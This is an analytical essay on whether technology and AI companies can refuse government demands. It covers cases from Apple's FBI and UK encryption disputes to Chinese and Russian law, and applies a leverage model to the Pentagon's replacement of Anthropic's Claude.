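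Unlike Yahoo, Apple could fight in public and did not have to comply until a judge had heard its objections. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter opposing the order. Apple's lawyers argued that Congress had declined to authorize such orders and that making engineers write code was compelled speech. They estimated the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The government replied that it wanted to open only one phone, and that the phone's owner, the killer's public employer, had agreed to the search.

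Apple won the only ruling on whether the Act authorized such orders. Judge James Orenstein issued it on 29 February 2016, in a Brooklyn drug case that had begun in October 2015. He decided that courts could not use the Act to give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted. His reasoning was close to that in *Youngstown*, but his ruling did not bind the judge in California. The day before the California hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement. A week later it announced that it had opened the California phone with outside help, and it dropped the case. It abandoned its Brooklyn appeal in April after someone supplied the passcode to the Brooklyn phone.

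Apple never wrote the software, and the FBI got into both phones, so neither side needed a higher court to settle the law. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had not consulted all its own specialists before searching for outside help, and that one unit knew of a contractor already close to a solution. The government had been telling a judge that only Apple could help. A court that hears the same claim about an AI developer would do well to ask whether anyone has verified it.

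### Britain's secret notice to Apple

British ministers have the explicit power that the FBI lacked. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets them give a company a technical capability notice, which the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) describes as a secret order to change a service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company can ask the minister to review it. The company cannot tell its customers, because gagging orders forbid recipients to release information about the notices, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

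The Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even in response to a lawful request. Computer Weekly, citing a tribunal document, reported that the notice was broader and covered all data that users stored on iCloud. The document relied on "assumed facts", which let judges consider whether an order would be lawful without confirming that it exists.

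News of the notice leaked, and in February Apple withdrew the setting from Britain. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concluded that Apple had apparently complied in effect. That seems right for British users, who lost the protection, but Apple kept it for everyone else. A company that sells worldwide can withdraw a feature from one market and keep it in the others, which a purely British company could not have done.

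Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal named the parties in April 2025. Ministers seem to have felt more pressure from Washington than from the tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* later reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and British officials told the paper that the Americans had stopped pressing them. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed.

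Apple sued again in July 2026. The tribunal's three judges had to decide whether the government could keep refusing to confirm the notice before anyone could argue about whether it was lawful (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They heard one part of the argument in public, another without the civil liberties groups that had also sued, and a third, closed part without Apple either. In the closed part, a lawyer instructed by the tribunal represented the absent parties' interests. Two members of the US Congress complained to the judges that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general on the matter but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

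On 19 November, UK judges found that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They thought "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027.

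A government spokesperson responded that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a serious argument, and Luckey made the same one against Anthropic. But the government weakened it by refusing for almost two years to tell voters that it had made the decision.

### Australia's three levels of assistance

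Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, agencies can start by asking a company for voluntary help and giving it legal immunity in return. If the company refuses, the head of an agency can order it to use an ability it already has. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can order it to build a new one. When the Act passed, a company that disobeyed faced a fine of about A$10 million. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to five years in prison.

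The Act forbids orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into a product. The term covers weaknesses that affect a whole class of technology, but not those aimed at a particular person's device. Critics doubted that engineers could always limit a weakness to one device, because software that opens one phone will often open others of the same model. Before the attorney-general orders a new capability, the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. Companies cannot use the usual statutory route to judicial review, but they can still ask the higher courts to find an order unlawful.

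Official reports on the first three years recorded dozens of voluntary requests from police agencies and no compulsory notices. Those figures leave out the intelligence agencies. The lack of compulsory notices might mean that officials were restrained, or that companies agreed quickly because they knew an order could follow, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

The Act covers anyone who provides an electronic service to users in Australia, so it probably applies to the developer of a hosted AI model. An agency could plausibly demand a suspect's conversations with the model. It would have much more trouble using the Act to obtain the model for the armed forces, because Parliament tied compulsory notices to the work of the police and the domestic security service.

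### The gap in Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin concluded that a European developer refusing a military use would be relying on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to. The AI Act's prohibitions would therefore also not restrict a defence ministry that had an "any lawful use" clause and used a system purely for defence.

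A contract can protect the developer quite well if the ministry signs it and the courts enforce it. If the ministry refuses to sign, the developer can only walk away, and national law may limit its freedom to do so. France, home of Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, revised its requisition law in 2023. The government can now requisition people, goods and services in response to certain threats to the nation, and can tell companies to fill defence orders first. Nobody has tested these powers on an AI model. Mistral builds models for defence, so it may be unlikely to test them.

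### What an appeal was worth

When companies disputed a government's demand, the strength of their position depended on whether the legislature had granted a specific power to make it, whether the public knew about it, and whether they had to comply before the courts ruled.

| Demand | Specific statute behind it? | Public at the time? | Company lost control or complied before a final ruling? | Result |
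|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord's aircraft parts, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The navy took over the plant |
| Montgomery Ward's operations, 1944–45 | Courts disagreed | Yes | Yes | The government kept them until the war was over |
| Steel mills, 1952 | No | Yes | Yes | The companies won |
| Yahoo's help with surveillance, 2007–08 | Yes | No | Yes | The government won |
| Apple's unlocking software, 2015–16 | No | Yes | No | No final ruling, and the FBI found another way in |
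| Access to iCloud in Britain, from 2025 | Yes | Only through leaks | In effect, by withdrawing a feature | Lawfulness undecided |

Governments did best when the legislature had given them a specific power, and did badly in court when they read a general power too broadly. War helped them get specific powers in the 1940s, but Britain and Australia passed theirs in peacetime. The claim that democracies let companies decline is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it holds up better for the kind of demand Anthropic refused. Surveillance laws make companies help the state reach somebody's data, while orders to supply goods for the military's own use were mostly issued in wartime or under the Defense Production Act.

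These cases probably make companies look more defiant than they are. A company that obeys a secret order and never sues leaves no public record, and Yahoo's case became known only because of a leak about something larger.

Governments also often end disputes before the highest court can rule. Officials returned Montgomery Ward's property just before the Supreme Court would have considered the case, and the FBI withdrew on the eve of its hearing against Apple. The British tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after the order was reportedly changed. Each had an innocent explanation: the war had ended, the phone had been unlocked, and the US government had complained. Still, the next company to receive such an order has no precedent to rely on.

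Secrecy made Yahoo's appeal much less useful. The company had experienced lawyers and a serious constitutional argument to take to court, but it could not see all the evidence or ask its customers for support, and it had to comply while it waited. The steel companies also had to obey first, but they got their mills back, in working order, within two months. An AI company that handed over its weights under a secret order might win its appeal and still not recover what it had lost, because a judge could order the agency to delete the model but would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

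## Can an AI company in China or Russia say no?

Chinese law gives companies a general duty to help the intelligence services and the police, and no clear way to stop a demand in court. This duty may not require an AI developer to supply a model for unrestricted military use, because most of the relevant laws concern intelligence, data or mobilisation for war. But officials seldom need a legal order to get a model, and they may not need the developer's consent if the weights are already public.

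### The duty to help the security services

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help from a particular organisation. The legislature amended the law in 2018 but kept the power to require assistance (summarised in Du and Yu, 2020).

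Under the law, these agencies include military intelligence, the state security service and parts of the police. Military intelligence could therefore demand an AI developer's help with intelligence work. It is not clear that an army unit could rely on the same article if it wanted a model to steer drones or plan supply routes. Intelligence officers may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return afterwards, but software is not on the list. Anyone who obstructs their work risks up to fifteen days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

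Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give the police and the state security service "technical support and assistance" when those agencies protect national security or investigate crimes (translated in Georgetown University CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Anyone who provides a network service is a network operator, so a developer that hosts a chatbot would have this duty. The legislature amended the law in October 2025 to add an article on AI. That article promises state support for research, training data and computing infrastructure, along with closer monitoring of risks, but does not oblige a developer to supply the state with a model. China still has no comprehensive AI law.

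The National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires companies to cooperate when the same two services need data, once officers complete "strict approval formalities". A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000). The maximum is less than a third of the daily fine that the US government sought against Yahoo. A large Chinese company could easily afford to refuse if the fine were the only risk.

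### What does Article 7 oblige a company to do?

Specialists in Chinese law disagree about how much Article 7 requires. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) argued that it moved companies' obligations from "defense" to "offense". An earlier counterespionage law had required them to prevent and stop spying against China, whereas the new one required them to help China collect intelligence. Tanner also pointed out that the drafters left "intelligence" undefined and tied it to a concept of national security broad enough to cover almost any subject. They did not explain whether a company that merely fails to help has "obstructed" anyone.

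Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, replied that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) criticised this reply as an admission that citizens do have to spy, with the only dispute being over when they must start.

Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, made the best case for a narrow reading of the law in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He noted that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism and that the law punishes only obstruction. Companies must help "in accordance with law", which might bring in limits from other statutes, such as the personal information law. Article 11 describes the intelligence agencies should collect as information about foreign-linked threats to national security, so Daum doubted that the drafters meant every company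 to gather or share information.

Daum's reading seems right for Article 7 alone, because the article is closer to a statement of civic duty than to an order. Article 14 is harder to reconcile with his reading because it lets an agency make a specific demand, and a company that refused would find it difficult to argue that it had not obstructed anything. The disagreement matters less than it might, though, since Daum also thought a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the statute provided.

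Huawei had a commercial reason to want a narrow reading of China's Intelligence Law, because foreign governments were deciding whether to trust its telecoms equipment. The Financial Times reported that Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator. The opinion argued that the law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work, but said China asks its companies to obey local law in other countries.

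The law professor Donald Clarke (2019) rejected the opinion at length in *The Zhong Lun Declaration*, though he noted that a colleague, Jacques deLisle, largely supported Huawei's position. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the opinion's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy party secretary. It added that a second review, by the British firm Clifford Chance, carried a disclaimer that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The managing partner's party post does not make the argument wrong, but a foreign customer had good reason to want a second opinion, and the Clifford Chance review did not really provide one.

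Huawei's argument concerned what the state can demand abroad, so even if it was right, it would be little help to an AI developer operating in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develop some of China's best-known models, have their headquarters and most of their engineers there.

### Contesting a demand

The Intelligence Law contains some protections. Agencies must respect organisations' rights, and officers who abuse their powers can be punished. Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that breaks the law and forbids retaliation against anyone who makes a report.

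Tanner noted that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. He found no explicit right to decline a demand, and no procedure for pausing an improper one or suing over it. China's administrative litigation law does let companies sue officials, but not over "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs. A company would also need a lawyer willing to bring the case, and 2016 regulations punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security.

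Chinese companies have no precedent like Yahoo's case, in which a court at least heard the company's objection. Foreign developers with staff in China may also be at risk. The US counterintelligence agency NCSC warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work.

### Mobilising AI developers for war

China's National Defense Mobilization Law comes closest to covering the demand that Anthropic refused. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* reported that the 2010 version required every organisation to accept requisition during a mobilisation. The analyst Devin Thorne told a US congressional commission that the system also lets the authorities requisition private resources in emergencies other than war (*China's National Defense Mobilization System*, 2024).

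China's legislature adopted a revised defence mobilisation law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), a new clause promotes advanced technologies in mobilisation and the development of capabilities in "emerging fields". CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* explained that Article 10 requires organisations to prepare in peacetime and to complete their assigned tasks once the state decides to mobilise. Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reported that anyone who refuses or deliberately delays could face penalties and fines.

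The revision seems to give the government more freedom to decide when and what to take. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) noted that the government may now mobilise when the country's "development interests" are under direct threat, which could allow it to act short of war. It added that the government could use the law to mobilise civilian AI companies. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* reported a change from "requisition", which suggests the state will return the property, to "expropriation", which doesn't. According to CPPR, local governments can requisition or expropriate property.

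It is less clear how directly this applies to AI models. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) listed the sectors with a duty to provide defence services. The list includes telecoms and cybersecurity but does not name AI, although Datenna, which sells information about Chinese companies, thought the clause on emerging fields covers it. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, the China analyst Samantha Hoffman found stronger evidence in the April draft, which extended duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. She concluded that Chinese law treats a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset".

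That fairly describes what could happen in a war over Taiwan, but in peacetime the law mostly requires companies to prepare. The American DPA is stronger in one respect, because the US president can make a company fill defence orders first without declaring an emergency or a mobilisation. Chinese officials probably feel less need for such a power, since they have other ways to get companies to cooperate.

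### Influence without a legal order

In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that China has moved away from state capitalism, in which the government owned large companies and steered investment to make the economy grow. They argue that the Communist Party now puts its own political survival ahead of growth and extends its influence into companies it doesn't own. This has blurred the boundary between the state and private business. A private company may carry out public functions, have state investors and contain a party organisation, so asking whether it would "refuse the state" assumes more separation between them than there is.

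Party organisations are the most widespread channel. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party activities, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok*, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, puts content reported by the cyber police into a special review queue. The company's party secretary had also expressed a wish to work similarly with most other government agencies. Such an arrangement doesn't require anyone to issue an order. A branch can also help the company. Huawei accepted one partly for protection, in a market where private firms needed political allies.

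The Chinese state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. An investor linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. The other two directors at the ByteDance subsidiary can outvote the state's appointee, but the appointee can hear about plans early and tell them what officials will think. ByteDance has said the stake has no effect on its business outside China.

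Licences matter more to an AI developer. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can delay these approvals, so they always have much the same leverage that the US government gained over Anthropic in June 2026. The state is also a large customer, directly and through the companies it owns, so a developer that offends the army may lose a provincial bank as a customer.

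The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A founder who needs permission to travel cannot easily refuse the state by moving the company abroad.

Chinese regulators informally warned the ride-hailing company Didi about unspecified data security concerns before it listed its shares in New York in 2021, but it went ahead. According to RANE's *Beijing passes a counterespionage law in the face of multiplying threats* (2023), a cybersecurity review led to a $1.2 billion fine, an 18-month ban from Chinese app stores and the company's departure from the New York exchange. The fine was about 16,000 times the maximum for refusing to hand data to the police. Didi had defied officials over a share sale rather than a request for help, but any technology executive deciding how to answer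 the security services would probably remember what happened to it.

### When Alibaba and Tencent kept their credit data

Chinese companies do sometimes refuse. In 2018 China's central bank backed a new credit-scoring company, Baihang, and wanted the large internet firms to give it records of their customers' borrowing. Ant, the finance company affiliated with Alibaba, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, were both shareholders in Baihang. In September 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that they were declining to hand over the data, which was among their most valuable assets.

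They held out for some time. Then, in November 2020, days before trading was due to start, regulators stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the central bank ordered Ant to restructure and end its "monopoly on information". That September, Ant's main consumer lending service began sending credit records to the central bank's database.

The refusal alone may not explain why financial regulators stopped the sale. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly attacked them ten days earlier, and they had ordinary reasons to worry about a lender that passed most of its risk to banks. Still, the case shows that two powerful companies could resist a government-backed project for at least a year, apparently by delaying and bargaining rather than going to court. But their objection was commercial. A company that refused on principle to help the army would be challenging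 the party's authority over the military, which is far more dangerous than a dispute over credit scores.

### Chinese models in the armed forces

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of developing civilian and military technology together, so that the People's Liberation Army can use what private companies invent. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won the most contracts, but of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. These companies had to bid for the work, so many must have wanted it, and the army has little reason to force a reluctant company when so many others are willing.

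DeepSeek's models spread through China's armed forces soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. A Reuters investigation that October found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. The tenders show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether the systems work or how much the PLA relies on them.

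American officials have gone further and accused companies of helping China's military. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond. In a memorandum described by the *Financial Times* in November 2025, the White House claimed that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military act against American targets. Alibaba called the claim false, and the newspaper could not verify it. Tencent called its inclusion on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies a mistake. When the US restricted trade with the developer Zhipu, citing its role in military modernisation, Zhipu disputed the basis for the restrictions.

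Some allegations concern theft rather than the army. Hoffman reported that, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a White House adviser accused the company of stealing capabilities from Anthropic.

The word "willingly" is the weak point in the claim about DeepSeek. American officials may have intelligence to support it, but they have published little, and 150 procurement records would not prove it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army unit or contractor can download a model, run it on a closed network and adapt it without telling the company.

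DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model prohibited military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT License, a standard software licence with no such limits. DeepSeek may simply have wanted a licence that programmers already knew and liked, and the old ban would have been difficult to enforce against the PLA anyway. The American company Meta had a similar ban in the licence for its open-weight Llama models, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot on Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back a model they had already downloaded.

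A developer of open-weight models can still refuse to send engineers, adapt the model for a weapon, or hand over an unreleased version. The PLA might want all three, especially if the best models stay private, and the state would use a legal order or a private request from a party secretary to get them.

### Refusals that outsiders cannot see

No leading Chinese AI developer appears to have publicly refused to work with the armed forces. The companies may feel they have no choice, or they may be happy to help, out of patriotism or for the money. They might also refuse fairly often and keep quiet about it.

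Public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Procurement records in any country list the contracts awarded, so they don't reveal which companies chose not to bid. Article 7 makes intelligence requests secret, and no Chinese company has published court papers about one, as Yahoo did in the United States. A Chinese newspaper could hardly report that a company had turned down the army. Denials are weak evidence too, because Alibaba and Tencent have foreign customers and investors, and so would deny military work whether or not they did it.

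Those same customers give the companies a motive to refuse quietly. A developer that hopes to sell in Europe, or to keep buying American chips, risks US sanctions if it works for the PLA. It could say it was short of staff or computing power, or let a contractor do the job using its open weights, and officials might accept the excuse. Outsiders would be unable to tell such a refusal from a case in which the state had never asked.

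### Russia: VKontakte and Yandex

In December 2013 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) told VKontakte, the country's largest social network, to hand over information about the organisers of groups supporting the protests in Ukraine. Its founder, Pavel Durov, refused, and the public could see the refusal because he later published the order. He sold his shares in January 2014, lost his post as chief executive in April, days after the publication, and left the country. By September a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, owned the whole network.

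Durov had also been fighting his shareholders, so his refusal may not be the only reason he lost the company. But the state could rely on the other owners, so it did not need to win a case against him.

Pavel Durov had more success refusing the Russian state from abroad. When the FSB demanded the means to decrypt messages on Telegram, his next company, he refused again. Russia blocked the service in April 2018, but people kept using it, and the authorities lifted the block two years later. Telegram had no staff or servers in Russia that the FSB could seize. Few AI developers could do the same, because they need large data centres, which the government of the host country could seize.

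Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops its own language models, tried to stay on good terms with the state. In 2009 it gave a state-owned bank a golden share that could block the sale of a large stake, and in 2019 it replaced this with a foundation that had wider veto powers and two seats on the board. Yandex still bargained over some demands. Russian media reported in 2019 that the FSB wanted encryption keys for Yandex's email and storage services and that the company had not supplied them. Yandex later said the two sides had found a solution but did not explain it.

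After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Yandex could no longer maintain that position. Its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York, and many of Yandex's engineers left Russia. In July 2024 the parent sold the Russian business, including the search engine and the language models, to a group of local managers and investors for about $5.4 billion, after the Russian government had insisted on a discount of at least half. The parent kept a data centre in Finland and around 1,300 employees, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out computing power for AI.

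## How much leverage does a refusing company have?

A refusal puts pressure on a state only if the state would be worse off without what the company withholds. That depends on how much better the withheld model is than the next best one, and on how long the state would take to switch.

### The cost of holding out

If the refused model is worth g more to the state each month than the best replacement, and replacing it takes T months, the state loses roughly g × T from the refusal. The company loses the contract revenue and bears any penalty.

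Suppose an army sorts intelligence reports with one company's model, and the company will not drop a use restriction. (The figures here are invented.) The model is worth $50 million a month more to the army than the next best one, and replacing it would take eight months, so losing it would cost the army $400 million. The company would lose a $150 million contract.

Who gives way also depends on how much each side cares about the restriction. Suppose removing it is worth $100 million to the army and keeping it is worth $500 million to the company. The army should then accept the restriction rather than lose the model, and the company should give up the contract rather than drop the restriction. If the government threatens a $2 billion penalty, the company would do better to drop the restriction, but the army would still do better to accept it than to lose the model, so each side has a reason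 to wait for the other to give in. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described the real dispute in early March as "a game of chicken".

The army can strengthen its position by finding better rivals, which lowers g, or by approving and installing them in advance, which lowers T.

| The army's position | g, per month | T | Cost of losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
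| Weak rivals, none installed | $50 million | 8 months | $400 million |
| Strong rivals, none installed | $10 million | 8 months | $80 million |
| Weak rivals, already installed | $50 million | 1 month | $50 million |
| Strong rivals, already installed | $10 million | 1 month | $10 million |

If removing the restriction is worth $100 million to the army, the company has enough leverage only when the rivals are weak and the army has installed none of them.

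The formula is crude. It holds g constant, but a rival may catch up during the switch. If g fell steadily from $50 million to nothing over the eight months, the army would lose $200 million rather than $400 million. The formula also assumes that the company stops supplying the model on the day it refuses. If the company continues until the replacement is ready, the army pays for the move but never goes without a model. A government may also fear that if it accepts one company's restriction, every other supplier will ask for one. Removing the restriction would then be worth much more to it than it would be for the single contract alone.

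### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, had a lot of leverage over Ukraine. Ukrainian troops came to depend on Starlink, its satellite internet network, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. The drones needed Starlink, which did not work near the Crimean coast, and Musk refused an urgent request to extend coverage there because he feared a major escalation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, but later corrected this, saying it had never been on.

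Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in September 2022 over territory that Ukrainian troops were retaking, including parts of the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Ukraine could not switch to another provider. In April 2025, two and a half years later, the European operator Eutelsat told Reuters that it had fewer than a thousand terminals in the country, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Both g and T were therefore very large. Ukraine also had few ways to threaten SpaceX, because the company's licences, launch sites and biggest government customer were in the United States. The US government could threaten SpaceX, but it paid the company instead. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which presumably gave it some say over coverage.

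### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had much less effect when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

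By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre. *The Guardian* reported that it did so within days of the first article, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Storage is a fairly standard product, so g was small. Microsoft took seven weeks after the article to make its decision because it does not read its customers' files. It learned of the alleged breach from journalists and checked it against its own business records.

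The refusal still had some value, since Microsoft stopped taking part in something its terms forbade. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, so neither side lost much.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

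The Pentagon did not punish Google and had little reason to. Google's head of cloud computing had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, and other companies were willing to do the work. Palantir became the most important of them. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help officers follow a battle and choose targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the project a little but did not stop it.

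Google has since returned to military work. It dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that July it signed a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million limit as Anthropic's. In December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for staff. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

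In March 2026 the Pentagon was still trying to bring Google's models into classified settings. Michael, its chief negotiator, told a podcast that he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms" (Ma). Under Hegseth's January memorandum, those terms should include an "any lawful use" clause. By October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was listing Google among the companies whose models the Pentagon used in place of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System, so Google may now be supplying a later version of Project Maven, which it had left.

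### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic looked much harder to replace than Google had been. When it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", which takes minutes. But staff also had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Users had also learned which of Claude's answers to double-check, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

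In mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the war with Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were meanwhile phoning small defence start-ups.

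On 10 September Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a Spanish version of a BBC story, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. Sankar confirmed on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations.

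T was therefore a little over seven months for the whole department and clearly shorter for Maven.

Estimating g is harder. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. If so, g had fallen to zero or below by September. But Michael had an incentive to call the switch a success, and Sankar's company sells software that lets customers change models easily. The users were also probably comparing new rivals with an ageing Claude, because the department had been removing Anthropic's products since March. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features such as AI agents, so a better model might not have closed the gap, and the comparison may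 not mean that g is large.

#### A refusal with very little interruption

The Pentagon avoided most of the loss, g × T, that Anthropic's refusal might have caused, because it kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. US forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran after Trump had ordered the government to stop using it. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered to help with the changeover and that Amodei did not want troops to be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

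That promise was decent, and sensible for a company that officials were accusing of planning sabotage. But it removed most of the pressure on the department to compromise. The department still had to pay for the migration, retrain its users and give up Anthropic's later models.

Anthropic had more at stake. Its own agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. It told the court that if the government's measures stood in full, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". On those figures, the potential loss was at least ten times the value of the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that a partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract had switched to a competitor for its work with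 the US Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate of its losses, and the March injunction prevented some of the damage. But even a much smaller loss would have exceeded the value of the contract. Anthropic must have cared a great deal about the two restrictions, or expected the courts to block the worst of the penalty.

Anthropic's position was stronger with Mythos, which parts of the government wanted within weeks of the designation, presumably because they saw no equally good substitute. The value of g can also differ between agencies. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was divided over the company in September.

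### Who can switch the model off?

A developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer in minutes, and the customer bears all of g from that day. Anthropic could not do this to the Pentagon because it had no way to reach the copies of Claude on the department's systems. It could only withhold the next version.

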